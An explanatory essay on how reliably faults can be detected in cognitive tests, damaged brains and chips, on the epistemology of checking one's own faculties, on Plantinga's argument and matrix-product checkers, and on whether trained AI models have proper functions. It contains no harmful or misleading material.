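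Working memory tests do well by this standard. *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks* lists studies linking working memory to school achievement, reading comprehension, mathematics and multitasking. The evidence for the Montreal test is more mixed. Its makers cite a correlation of 0.87 with the Mini-Mental State Examination, but two tests can agree because both partly measure schooling, and the Mini-Mental had missed most people with mild impairment. The differences between groups are better evidence. On most of the tasks, the healthy volunteers did best, people with mild impairment did worse and people with Alzheimer's disease did worst.

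### Why a dependable effect can rank people badly

A test can also measure the right thing and still be bad at showing how people differ. In the flanker task, a person presses a key to show which way an arrow points. She is slower when the arrows beside it point the opposite way, and the extra time is a common measure of how well people ignore distractions. Almost everyone shows this delay, so it is easy to reproduce in an experiment but hard to use for comparing individuals.

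Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, explain why with a formula for the repeatability of scores:

repeatability = B / (B + S + E)

B is the variance between people, S is the variance between sessions (if everyone improves with practice, for instance), and E is random error. Suppose E is 100 and S is zero. If B is 300, repeatability is 0.75. If people are more alike and B is 50, repeatability falls to 0.33, although the measurements are just as precise. An experimenter wants people to be alike, because the average effect is then easier to detect, whereas a clinician needs them to differ.

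Hedge and his colleagues gave students the flanker task twice, three weeks apart, with 720 trials each time. In the first group, the repeatability of students' response times was 0.74 when the arrows agreed and 0.66 when they disagreed, but the repeatability of the difference between the two times was only 0.40. Most of the variation between students was in what the two times share, such as a student's general speed, and subtracting one time from the other removes it. In a second group, the repeatability of the difference was 0.57. For the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink while ignoring a word that names another colour, it was 0.60 in the first group and 0.66 in the second. Psychologists usually want at least 0.8 for clinical use.

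Low repeatability also makes it hard to tell whether two tests measure the same ability. The delays on the flanker and Stroop tasks correlated at only 0.14. A standard correction for measurement error raises this to 0.25, which is still low for two tasks meant to measure the same kind of control. Some other pairs of measures correlated negatively, so measurement error is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

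The tasks are still useful for detecting a difference between the averages of two groups, such as people given a drug and people given a placebo. Some measures, such as simple reaction time, also rank individuals well, and psychologists can improve others. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes a modified flanker task that ranked people reliably in fewer than 100 trials. The Montreal test had a repeatability of 0.92 in a group of 26 that included both patients and healthy people. Scores vary widely in such a mixed group, which raises the repeatability, as the formula shows. The figure is therefore weaker evidence of how well the test would rank 26 healthy people.

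### Learning from brain damage

All these tests treat the mind as a closed box, but strokes, injuries and operations sometimes damage one ability and spare another. When a patient fails one task but performs normally on another, psychologists call it a single dissociation. This doesn't prove that the tasks depend on different parts of the mind, because one task may be harder than the other. Someone with a sprained ankle may be able to walk but not run, although he uses the same ankle for both.

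A double dissociation, in which two patients show opposite patterns of impairment, rules out the explanation that one task is simply harder than the other. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, who had severe epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could repeat a row of digits about as well as other people, but he soon forgot whom he had been talking to. A patient known as K.F., whom Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice studied in the 1960s, could reliably repeat only one or two digits but learnt lists of words normally. Holding digits in mind and forming lasting memories therefore probably depend on at least partly separate mechanisms.

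This reasoning assumes that damage removes one part and leaves the others working as before, which is often untrue of brains. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) describes several complications. An injury can disturb distant brain areas that have no direct connection to the injured one. If two areas can do the same job, losing either may have no visible effect. In the Sprague effect, a second injury partly restores an ability that the first disrupted, much as a boat that veers after losing an oar on one side goes straight again after losing one on the other. People also recover, so a test six months after a stroke may show how well the rest of the brain has taken over rather than what the damaged area used to do.

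Fakhar and Hilgetag illustrated the problem with a small artificial neural network trained to play the arcade game Space Invaders. They silenced its units one at a time. Silencing one unit, along with all 11 of its connections, made almost no difference to the score, yet cutting only that unit's connection to itself did more harm than cutting any other connection. They then silenced many combinations of units and, for each unit, averaged how much the score changed when they silenced it as well. On this measure, the unit that had seemed unimportant was the most important. Doctors cannot do the same with patients, because they can study only the damage that patients already have.

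Another criticism is that one area of the brain usually takes part in many activities, so an injury cannot reveal what the area is for. *From Action to Cognition* answers that these studies have mainly succeeded in separating abilities, and that locating them in the brain is a different task. This answers the criticism well, because Molaison and K.F. would be evidence for two kinds of memory even if nobody knew where their injuries were. The reply is less helpful with redundancy and recovery, which can hide an ability's dependence on a mechanism wherever the mechanism is.

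### A microprocessor with damaged transistors

Nobody knows the right answer for a brain, so it is hard to tell how far to trust such methods. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried them on the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers understand completely. It dates from 1975 and has 3,510 transistors, and they used a simulation of it accurate enough to run the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, had already imagined a neuropsychologist studying computers that had been hit with a hammer.

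Jonas and Kording damaged the transistors one at a time by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. For 1,565 transistors, the damage made no difference. For 1,560 it stopped all three games, for 200 it stopped two, and for 186 it stopped only one. (These numbers add up to 3,511, one too many.)

Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to describe some of the chip's transistors as Donkey Kong transistors. The transistors belong to circuits that do simple jobs such as adding two bits, and the games are programs that use these circuits in different ways. If Donkey Kong is the only game tested that needs a certain transistor at the start, an untested game may still need it. If the chip were a brain, however, a researcher might announce that she had found the Donkey Kong transistors. She could report a double dissociation if removing one transistor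 stopped only Donkey Kong and removing another stopped only Space Invaders.

A transistor forced to stay on is much like the stuck lines that chip testers look for. Testers can learn a lot from such faults because they have the circuit diagram and choose inputs to reveal each one. Jonas and Kording had only three inputs, the games, which revealed about 55 per cent of the faults. The 1,565 transistors that seemed unnecessary may just have been idle while the games were starting.

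Other methods gave similar results. Some transistors switched more often when the latest dot on the screen had a certain brightness, as nerve cells may respond to a certain brightness. But none of the five that Jonas and Kording examined was directly involved in setting the dot's brightness. Regions of the chip also had rhythms resembling brain waves, but these rhythms were by-products of its work. One analysis picked out the chip's clock and the signal for switching between reading and writing memory, but it fell far short of explaining how the chip computes.

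Many neuroscientists thought the comparison unfair, and some told Jonas that he was attacking a straw man. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute calls it "provocative, but misleading". He points out that brains have spare circuits, change as they learn, and evolved to be specialised, whereas a microprocessor can run any program. His point about specialisation is the strongest. Nobody designed a part of the 6502 for Donkey Kong, so there was none to find, but people may well have parts of the brain specialised for recognising faces. Spare circuits and learning make brains harder to study by damaging them, since both hide the effects of an injury.

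Jonas and Kording agree that one shouldn't generalise too freely from chips to brains, and that damaging transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as an addition. Psychologists attempt something similar when they design a task to depend on one ability, though such tasks are very hard to find. The experiment is best taken as a warning against studying damage without a theory of what the parts might be doing. That warning doesn't apply to a surgeon who wants to know whether removing some tissue will leave a patient unable to speak. She needs to know whether the tissue is necessary for speech, and can operate safely without knowing how it works.

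### Six conditions for testing people

A pass on a hardware test is good evidence when six conditions hold. Tests of people meet some of these conditions much better than others.

A question about today's date has a factual answer, but there is no independent specification for how many of five words a healthy woman of 75 should remember. Clinicians therefore compare her score with those of similar people. As with Christopher Boorse's standard for diseased hearts, this comparison could miss damage that affected everyone.

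Most of the tasks have reference answers, so these are much less of a problem. The final verdict is harder to check. The memory clinics in Montreal made their diagnoses without the new test, but they used other memory tests, which may have had some of the same weaknesses.

Doctors have part of a fault model. They know that Alzheimer's disease usually affects memory early, so they test memory with particular care. But nobody can list all the ways a mind might go wrong, so nobody can calculate the coverage of a test. The Montreal test, for example, has no task that involves judging other people's characters, so a patient whose only difficulty was with that could get the full score of 30.

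An examiner controls what she asks but has little access to the mental steps between question and answer. She can sometimes learn more about them by giving a well-chosen hint. If a patient can't recall the word "daisy" but picks it out from a list, he probably stored it and had trouble retrieving it. Brain scans can show that tissue has shrunk, but usually not which mental step has failed as a result.

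Patients also have no interchangeable copies. According to *Understanding the mind-brain relationship through focal neurodegenerative pathology*, no two patients have identical injuries, and the average of a group may describe none of its members. The closest thing to an undamaged copy of a patient is the same patient a few years earlier. Someone whose test score falls from 30 to 27 has passed both times, but may have lost more ability than someone who has always scored 25.

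Finally, people don't always behave in a test as they do elsewhere, and taking the test can change them. Reading a memory chip barely changes it, but a patient may remember the five words from her last visit. When 26 people took the Montreal test twice, about five weeks apart, the average change was 0.9 points, which may partly reflect practice. The standard deviation of the changes was 2.5 points, so a patient could easily cross the cut-off without any change in her health. Examiners can use versions with different words, as long as they are equally difficult. People also adopt strategies. In one task that Hedge and colleagues studied, participants had to respond quickly unless they heard a tone, and some seem to have slowed down to wait for the tone in only one of the two sessions.

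Testing in a quiet room also leaves out many of the difficulties of ordinary life, such as interruptions and having to remember something without being prompted. Clinicians therefore ask the patient how she manages her shopping, bills and appointments. They also ask her family, partly because some people with failing memories don't notice the decline.

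## Whether a mind can check its own reliability

People judge how well their minds are working by using those same minds, so a fault in someone's thinking can also keep them from noticing it. For example, a patient whose memory is failing may not notice the decline.

### When self-assessment fails too

Hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen, endangers pilots because the air thins with height. Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, quotes a pilots' magazine which warns that someone with hypoxia may feel more confident and relaxed than usual. Air forces therefore teach aircrew to recognise their own symptoms. *Hyperventilation and Hypoxia Hangover During Normobaric Hypoxia Training in Hawk Simulator* describes an exercise in which young military pilots breathed gas with 6 per cent oxygen, compared with 21 per cent in ordinary air. On average, they noticed their symptoms when their blood oxygen saturation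 had fallen to 69 per cent. A healthy person's is normally above 95 per cent, and the US Navy stops such exercises at 60. The pilots then generally took 25 to 42 seconds to complete the emergency procedures, but one took 340. They knew they were there for hypoxia training, so they probably noticed their symptoms more easily than they would on an ordinary flight.

*Contributions of Hypoxia-Awareness Training to the Familiarization of Personal Symptoms* covers 656 people who became hypoxic on US Air Force flights. Of the 606 who had trained in an altitude chamber, a sealed room in which pumps thin the air, 3.8 per cent lost consciousness, compared with 94 per cent of the 50 who had not. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of training, because an untrained person with mild hypoxia might never realise it and so never report it. Some aircrew discovered their hypoxia by inspecting the oxygen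 system, which did not require them to feel that anything was wrong. Milder hypoxia may do less harm. *Hypoxia awareness and symptom dynamics under aviation-related simulated exposure* found no measurable loss of accuracy on two mental tests when people breathed 9 per cent oxygen, equivalent to flying at 20,300 feet.

Brain damage can also leave patients unaware of their own disorder, a condition called anosognosia. According to *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, some people paralysed on one side by a stroke insist that they can climb stairs, or claim to have made movements they have not made. *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect* summarises a 2004 study by Marcel and colleagues, in which 12 of 42 stroke patients with damage to the right half of the brain (29 per cent) did not know about their weakness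 on one side. Since most patients did know, losing movement is not enough to cause the loss of awareness, and the stroke has presumably damaged a second mechanism in those who lose both.

Neglect, in which a patient ignores everything on one side, is more like hypoxia, because a patient who ignores things on his left would have to pay attention to his left to notice. In Marcel's study, 8 of 16 patients with neglect were unaware of it, and in a later study by Ronchi and colleagues, all 17 were unaware. Jehkonen and colleagues found that ten of 57 patients knew about their weakness but not their neglect, and two knew about their neglect but not their weakness. People's awareness of their own faults therefore seems to depend on several mechanisms that can fail separately. Awareness can also be partial. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* describes patients who deny that a limb is paralysed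 but avoid tasks that require it.

### Using perception to defend perception

A doctor can see that the patient's arm has not moved because her own eyes are working. But how does she know that they are? The American philosopher William Alston argued that nobody can show that a basic source of belief, such as perception, memory or reasoning, is reliable without relying on that source. The simplest case for perception is its track record, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains:

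1. On Monday someone looked at a thermometer and believed that it read 20 degrees, and it did.
2. On Tuesday someone heard a bell and believed that it was ringing, and it was.
3. The same is true of nearly every perceptual belief in a large sample.
4. Perception is therefore reliable.

To check whether a thermometer read 20 degrees, somebody has to look at it again, which again relies on perception. Alston called this epistemic circularity, which means relying on a faculty to show that the same faculty is reliable. It is subtler than ordinary circular reasoning because the conclusion is not one of the premises. Using another source to check perception only postpones the problem, because someone would have to show that the other source is reliable too, and the number of sources is limited.

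One response is to accept some circularity. Many philosophers hold that a reliable process can give people justified beliefs even if they have never shown it to be reliable. If perception is reliable, the beliefs in the track record are justified, and so is the conclusion drawn from them. Alston accepted this but saw that it achieves little, since a fortune-teller could equally say that if her crystal ball is reliable, its record shows that it is.

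The philosopher Jonathan Vogel gives the example of Roxanne, who trusts her car's fuel gauge without knowing whether it is accurate. Whenever it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right again. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Even if she is right, her method seems worthless, because it would have led her to the same conclusion about a gauge stuck at "full".

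A second response is to trust one's faculties by default. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued that using reason to defend reason is like asking a man whether he is honest. He thought people know directly, by common sense, that their faculties are reliable. But common sense is then one more faculty that people have to trust. Crispin Wright holds instead that people are entitled to trust perception without evidence, because an inquiry that took nothing for granted could never begin. Critics reply that this gives a practical reason to trust perception without showing that it is reliable. They are right, but the practical point still matters, because it means that people can rely on their eyesight until they have a particular reason to doubt it.

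The remaining response appeals to coherence. Ernest Sosa argues that people have a better kind of knowledge when their beliefs fit with an account of how they formed them. James Van Cleve objects that this makes knowledge no harder to get, because Roxanne's beliefs about her tank and her gauge fit together perfectly. Coherence is stronger evidence when it comes from sources that could have disagreed. Roxanne could check her gauge by dipping a rod into the tank, and someone whose eyes went wrong at random would keep reaching for cups that his hand could not find. A systematic error might produce no such conflict, just as a faulty processor core could recover the original text from its own faulty encryption. Agreement between the senses is therefore good evidence against a fault in one of them, but weak evidence against a fault they share.

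### What the pilot should believe

Suppose a pilot calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, and she knows that pilots at this height get such calculations right only half the time. In fact, hypoxia has not affected her, and her calculation is correct. Elga, who introduced the example, thinks she should still become much less confident. Her altitude is evidence that she may have reasoned in a way she would herself reject, even though it has nothing to do with how much fuel is in the tank.

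Christensen (2010) gives a similar example in *Higher-Order Evidence*. A volunteer learns that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, and correctly concludes that Ferdinand is not a bull. The experimenters then tell him that his coffee contained a drug that makes 80 per cent of people get such puzzles almost always wrong while feeling normal. His confidence should drop sharply, although a friend who has not drunk the coffee can remain sure of the same answer. Christensen adds that even a perfect reasoner should lose confidence in this situation, because she too can receive misleading evidence that something is wrong with her.

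One proposal is that a person's confidence in a conclusion should match how often she would expect to be right in such circumstances, setting aside the reasoning that led her to it. On this proposal, the pilot should be 50 per cent confident. If people who resist the drug always solve the puzzle and the others never do, the volunteer should be 20 per cent confident. They have to set their reasoning aside because otherwise the pilot could argue that she can't be hypoxic, since she has just done a difficult calculation correctly.

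The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes two groups of critics. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and others think that the pilot should keep her belief about the fuel while believing that her figures probably do not support it. Sophie Horowitz objects that a pilot who did this on many flights could count every answer as correct and conclude that she was immune to hypoxia, much as Roxanne concluded that her gauge was reliable. The second group, including Michael Titelbaum and Declan Smithies, holds that an ideally rational person cannot be wrong about what her evidence supports. On this kind of view, the pilot should dismiss the warning if her calculation was sound, but a pilot who had miscalculated would feel just as entitled to dismiss it.

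Thomas Kelly, who also doubts that evidence should be set aside, objects that doing so is too lenient on careless people. A pilot who botched the calculation could end up with the same 50 per cent confidence as one who did it perfectly. Christensen replies that the careful pilot is still more rational, because she made no mistake. The critics are right that the fuel figures still support the same answer, as anyone on the ground could confirm. But the pilot can't tell whether she is reading them correctly, so it would be reckless to fly on without checking.

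It is harder to say how far such doubts should spread. If people had to give up every belief that they had no independent reason to trust, Alston's argument would leave them with very few beliefs. Christensen and Katia Vavova therefore distinguish lacking an independent reason to trust one's judgement from having a good independent reason to think it mistaken, as the pilot does. They point out that widespread scepticism follows only if people must give up their beliefs in the first case.

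Elga draws a further distinction, similar to the one between malfunction and design error. Suppose a scholar tossed a coin to choose between Harvard and Oxford, went to Oxford, and knows that he would have reached the opposite view on some philosophical question at Harvard. If Oxford made him careless in applying his own standards of argument, he is like the pilot and should be less confident. If it gave him different standards, which he applies perfectly, Elga thinks the coin toss adds nothing to the general worry that anyone's standards might be wrong. That worry is still not trivial, and the scholar cannot answer it by checking whether he has followed his own standards.

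### Plantinga's argument about evolution

The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga argues that some people do have a positive reason to distrust all their faculties. They are the people who believe that evolution produced their minds and that there is no God. He developed this argument in *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993), alongside a theory of knowledge based on proper function. He calls whatever turns a true belief into knowledge "warrant", and holds that a belief has it only under four conditions:

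| Condition | A belief that would not meet it |
|---|---|
| The faculties that produce the belief are functioning properly | A stroke patient's belief that he has just raised his paralysed arm |
| They are in an environment that suits them | A pilot's belief about her fuel when she is short of oxygen |
| The part of the design plan that governs the belief is aimed at truth | A dying man's belief that he will recover, if it comes from a mechanism for keeping his spirits up |
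| The plan is a good one, so that beliefs formed in this way are usually true | A belief from a faculty that works exactly as planned but whose plan is mistaken, as the Pentium's was |

Plantinga defines a design plan as the way a thing is supposed to work, and leaves open whether God or evolution supplied it. But he argues that nobody has managed to explain proper function without a designer, which is close to John Burgess's view that there is no purpose without an agent.

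The argument about evolution does not depend on this theory of knowledge. Let N be naturalism, the view that there is no God or anything like God. Let E be the claim that human faculties evolved as biologists describe, and R the claim that those faculties are reliable. The argument, which Merricks (2002), in *Conditional Probability and Defeat*, also sets out in outline, then runs:

1. P(R | N & E), the probability that our faculties are reliable if naturalism and evolution are both true, is low or impossible to estimate.
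2. Someone who accepts N and E, and sees this, has a reason to give up believing that her own faculties are reliable.
3. She then has a reason to give up every belief that her faculties have produced, including N and E.
4. Nothing can remove this reason, because any argument against it would come from the same faculties.
5. It is therefore irrational to accept N and E together.

Plantinga supports the first premise by noting that natural selection favours useful behaviour, whatever the animal believes. He imagines a prehistoric man called Paul who wants to stroke a tiger but thinks the best way to do so is to run away from it. Paul's belief is false, but it keeps him alive. In a later book, Plantinga supposes that each belief has an even chance of being true. If a person has 1,000 independent beliefs, the probability that at least three quarters are true is then less than 1 in 10^58.

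That tiny number depends heavily on the assumption that the beliefs are independent. A person's beliefs about tigers, trees and rivers all depend on the same eyes, so they tend to be right or wrong together. The even chance is also questionable. Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, point out that selection can only choose among variants that actually arise. Zebras run from predators instead of shooting them because zebras with machine guns never arose, not because running works better. Similarly, Plantinga would have to show that our ancestors could easily have had whole systems of useful false beliefs, which kept them out of trouble with rivers, fires and relatives as well as tigers. Imagining a few such beliefs, like Paul's, is not enough.

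Law (2012), in *Naturalism, Evolution and True Belief*, argues that selection could favour true beliefs even if the content of a belief had no effect on behaviour. He suggests that a belief's content is conceptually linked to the behaviour that goes with it. Suppose some state of a thirsty animal's brain regularly makes it walk south. It would be odd to say that this state was the belief that there is water to the north. If it is the belief that there is water to the south, the animals that find water and survive will mostly be those whose belief is true. Ruth Millikan's account of the frog has a similar result, since on her view a state represents whatever had to be present when that state helped the frog's ancestors.

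These replies make the first premise doubtful for beliefs about food, predators and nearby objects. Such beliefs can still be wrong, since selection also favours alarms that are usually false. The replies give little reason to trust beliefs about quantum physics or the existence of God, which had no obvious effect on whether our ancestors found water. Reliability probably varies from subject to subject, and a single figure for P(R | N & E) doesn't show that variation.

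Plantinga has admitted an error in a second argument. In the 1993 book, he also tried to show that naturalism and evolution are probably not both true, using Bayes' theorem:

P(N & E | R) = P(R | N & E) × P(N & E) / P(R)

Plantinga took P(R) to be close to 1, because people are confident that their faculties are reliable. But that figure takes background knowledge into account, while his low figure for P(R | N & E) leaves it out. Fitelson and Sober criticised this argument, and in *Probability and defeaters* (2003) Plantinga conceded that it confused the two kinds of probability. He thought that it could be repaired and that his main argument was unaffected.

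An obvious objection to the main argument's second premise is that people know more than N and E. The chance of being dealt four aces from a well-shuffled pack is tiny, but a player who can see four aces in her hand shouldn't doubt that she has them. Plantinga answers that a naturalist can't appeal to what she sees, because her eyesight is among the faculties in question. He compares her to someone who has taken a drug that makes thinking unreliable in 95 per cent of people, and who therefore can't reassure himself by thinking the matter over.

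The comparison works only if the probability is low. If it is impossible to estimate, the naturalist has no independent reason to trust her faculties, but by Alston's argument neither does anyone else. Plantinga says a believer in God is better off because she expects God to have made her faculties reliable, and so has no reason to doubt them. This makes her beliefs consistent, but she formed them with those same faculties, so they can't independently confirm that the faculties are reliable, any more than the man in Reid's example can prove his honesty by giving his word.

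### Checking an answer without repeating the work

Computer scientists have found a way to check some answers without trusting the program that produced them. In the 1980s Manuel Blum proposed the program checker, a second program that examines each answer. UC Davis' *Lecture 10* defines a checker as one that always accepts a program that is right on every input, and almost certainly reports an error if the program is wrong on the current input. Passing the check shows that this particular answer is very probably right, but not that the program is reliable in general.

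One of the best-known checks is older. According to *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* (2016), Freivalds published it in 1977. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes about n³ multiplications by the usual method. Suppose a program claims that the product of A and B is C. The checker does the following:

1. It chooses a column r of n zeros and ones at random.
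2. It multiplies B by r, and then A by the result, to get A(Br).
3. It multiplies C by r to get Cr.
4. It rejects C if A(Br) and Cr differ.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program gives 51 instead of 50. There are four possible choices of r:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
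| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error found |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error found |

*A Simplified Proof For The Application Of Freivalds' Technique* (2009) also shows that a wrong product of any size passes with a probability of at most one half. Suppose an entry in column j of C is wrong. If the other numbers in r stay the same, changing the jth from 0 to 1 changes the gap between A(Br) and Cr, in the row with the error, by exactly the size of the error. The gap therefore can't be zero for both values, so at least one of them reveals the error. After twenty rounds with fresh random columns, the chance of missing it is at most 1 in 2^20, or 1 in 1,048,576.

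*Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) explains that each round needs only three multiplications of a matrix by a column, about 3n² steps in all. For matrices with 1,000 rows, twenty rounds take about 60 million multiplications, while calculating the product again would take a billion. The choice of r must be random because a check that always compares the same row and column totals will always miss the same patterns of cancelling errors, whereas every wrong product fails the check for some choice of r.

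Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, want a checker to be faster than the best known program for the task. A faster checker can't simply repeat the calculation, so it is less likely to repeat the mistake. But its verdict still depends on its own arithmetic, its source of random numbers, and being given the right A and B. If the checker runs on the same faulty processor as the program, one fault may corrupt both. Nor does it test whether the product was what anybody needed. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* describes the gain as a transfer of trust from a complex program to a simple checker, which may be short enough to prove correct. That is more than Roxanne achieved with her gauge, although whoever checks the proof has to trust their own reasoning.

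Checking an answer doesn't always take less work than calculating it. *Maverick* (2026) points out that Freivalds's method saves no work when multiplying a matrix by a single column, because the check takes about as much work as the multiplication.

Some human tasks have a check that is easier than the task itself. It can take several minutes to solve an anagram but only seconds to check that the letters match, and anyone can check a long division by multiplying. People who choose the wrong cards in Wason's task can often see the mistake once someone points it out. The pilot can read an oxygen gauge, which is much easier than recalculating her fuel, or radio her figures to someone on the ground. But a simple check doesn't help someone who has lost the ability to carry it out. A patient who believes that he has raised his paralysed arm may still believe it after looking at the arm.

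Other judgements have no simple check. A juror who doubts her verdict can only go over the same evidence again or ask the other jurors, who heard the same witnesses and may share her prejudices. A weather forecaster, by contrast, can wait a day to see whether her forecast of rain was right.

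## Whether trained AI systems have proper functions

A language model, the main component of chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a program that continues a text. Engineers write the program that trains the model, but nobody writes the rules that the trained model follows when it answers a question. Like a processor, it has makers who wanted something from it, but its workings, like those of a brain, came from a long process that nobody planned in detail. Before calling such a system faulty, one has to decide what it is supposed to do, and the answer can depend on whether one considers what its makers wanted or the process that shaped it.

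### Makers, training and users

Ferrario (2025) explains in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* that philosophers have traced the functions of artefacts to designers' intentions, users' practices and the artefacts' history of selection. Any of these could supply a standard of proper function for a trained system.

Ferrario classifies AI systems by what their designers built them to do, such as predicting how likely a borrower is to repay. He also lists capabilities that a system must maintain to work correctly where people use it. Developers often retrain these systems, which changes their inner workings. On his view, a retrained system can still be the same one if it has the same task and maintains those capabilities to a compatible level. This account suits credit scoring well, because a bank can say what the scores are for and later see who repaid.

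A chatbot has no single task of this kind, so some developers publish long documents about how it should behave. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has revised its Model Spec several times since 2024. Anthropic, which makes Claude, rewrote its constitution in January 2026. The Model Spec says whose instructions take priority when they conflict, while the constitution relies more on values and judgement than on rules. Both say the model should be honest about its uncertainty. Both companies admit that their models do not fully match the documents, and they treat the mismatch as a shortcoming of the model, so the documents are specifications, like an architect's drawing of a door.

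The specifications of AI models are much looser than those of processors, for which an industry standard determines the last digit of a quotient. No document determines the best answer to someone who asks whether to leave her job. Engineers can be sure that a model has departed from its specification if it invents a source, but they might disagree about whether an answer was too cautious.

The second possible standard is what training selected for, which may differ from what the developers wanted. A school may want its pupils to understand history but give marks only for dates, and its pupils will then learn dates. The third is what people use the system for. A lawyer may use a chatbot to find past cases, and a novelist may use the same chatbot to invent them. On Houkes and Vermaas's account of artefacts, each user can ascribe her intended function to the chatbot if she has good reason to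 believe the chatbot can perform it. One model can therefore have several functions at once, and an invented case may be a failure for the lawyer but a success for the novelist.

### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

A model's behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In gradient descent, the training program measures the error in the model's output, calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce that error, and changes each weight slightly in that direction. It then repeats this with more examples.

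Gradient descent differs from the natural selection of hearts in two ways. It adjusts a single set of weights instead of choosing among competing sets. It also calculates which change would help before making it, whereas a variant heart had to exist before it could help or harm its owner. The process is more like a potter correcting the shape of a single bowl. If selection requires a choice among copies, as the older selected-effects account holds, gradient descent does not select the model as a whole.

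The parts of the model are better candidates for having proper functions, because Garson allows synapses to acquire functions without being copied. But weights would also have to meet his requirement that competitors affect one another through a common resource.

A very small network shows how weights might meet this requirement. Suppose it must predict a reward of 1 by adding two weights, one for seeing a coin and one for seeing a wall, and the coin and wall always appear together during training. The error is 1 minus the sum of the weights, and gradient descent raises both weights equally until the error is gone. If both start at 0, they finish at 0.5. If the wall's weight starts at 0.8 and the coin's at 0, the error is only 0.2, so they finish at 0.9 and 0.1. The wall's higher starting weight leaves less error to raise the coin's weight, much as one animal drinking at a water hole can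 leave little water for another.

It is debatable whether error is a resource in Garson's sense, since nothing in the network needs it to survive. The comparison is closer when developers also shrink every weight a little at each training step, as they commonly do. A weight then keeps its size only if the corrections keep restoring it, so it lasts because of what it contributes.

Later training often looks more like selection. In one method of preference tuning, people compare pairs of answers, and the training program makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable. These answers are real alternatives, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 and one answer can gain only if others lose. The process resembles the way the infant learns to use a piercing cry, and on Garson's view that learning gives the cry a function. Developers also train several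 versions of a model, release the one they judge best and copy it to many machines, which counts as selection among whole models even on the older account.

Someone who rejects Garson's extension can reach a similar result through Ruth Millikan's derived functions. Garson reports Brandon Conley's argument that a surviving synapse gets its function from the brain's pruning mechanism, which natural selection favoured. A weight could likewise get a function from the training program, which engineers built to produce weights that reduce error. Trained parts therefore probably have functions of some kind, even if gradient descent by itself is not selection, but it is harder to establish what those functions are.

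### What training might make the parts for

The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which they revised for publication in 2026, argue that training can give a model's internal states the function of carrying information about the world. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who wrote the training text had seen dogs, storms and elections, so patterns in the text carry information about these things. The link is indirect, but so is most people's link to enriched uranium.
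2. Training can preserve an internal state because the information it carries helps the model produce better outputs.
3. The state then has the function of carrying that information, and it misrepresents the world when the information is wrong.

The second step is the most difficult, because the first stage of training, called pre-training, rewards the model only for predicting the next word or part of a word. The argument therefore relies mainly on preference tuning. If judges rank pairs of answers solely by how true they are, tuning preserves the internal states that make true answers more likely, and whether an answer is true depends on the world outside the text. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) draws a similar distinction between pre-training, which favours probable continuations, and tuning, which rejects inappropriate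 answers because of what they mean.

Grindrod objects that such a minor stage of training would be an odd thing to make this difference, since models get most of their abilities from pre-training. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that how impressive a system is and whether its states have the function of representing something are separate questions. This is a good reply, since even a crude thermometer has the function of measuring temperature and a beautifully made ornament doesn't.

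They argue more tentatively that pre-training may be enough in some narrow domains. Their example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only to predict moves from written records of the board game Othello. Researchers found patterns in its activity that matched the contents of each square: the current player's piece, the opponent's piece or nothing. When the researchers changed the pattern for one square from "yours" to "mine", the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. A network that tracks the board can predict moves in games it has never encountered, which helps explain why training would preserve such patterns. But Othello has fixed rules and a small board, unlike most human conversation.

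If functions depend on history, nobody can identify a model's functions from its weights alone. *The Vector Grounding Problem* illustrates this with "Swamp LLM", a version of the Swampman story in which an untrained model receives random weights that match those of a fully trained one by chance. The two models answer every question identically, but on this account the random one has no functions, so none of its answers can be a malfunction. Even brief further training would begin to give it some functions. The case is too improbable to matter in practice, but it shows that examining the weights could not by itself establish a malfunction.

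In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, a reply that appeared in 2026 in a journal issue dated 2023, Cojocariu grants that training is genuine selection but argues that it selects for adequate language, and that any connection with the world belongs to the raters. A frog goes hungry if its eyes mislead it, whereas a language model is deprived of nothing if it describes flies wrongly. Raters care whether an answer is true, but they apply that standard to a piece of text, and the model gets only a score. Cojocariu imagines settlers on Mars using a model trained on Earth, which still suggests stepping outside for fresh air.

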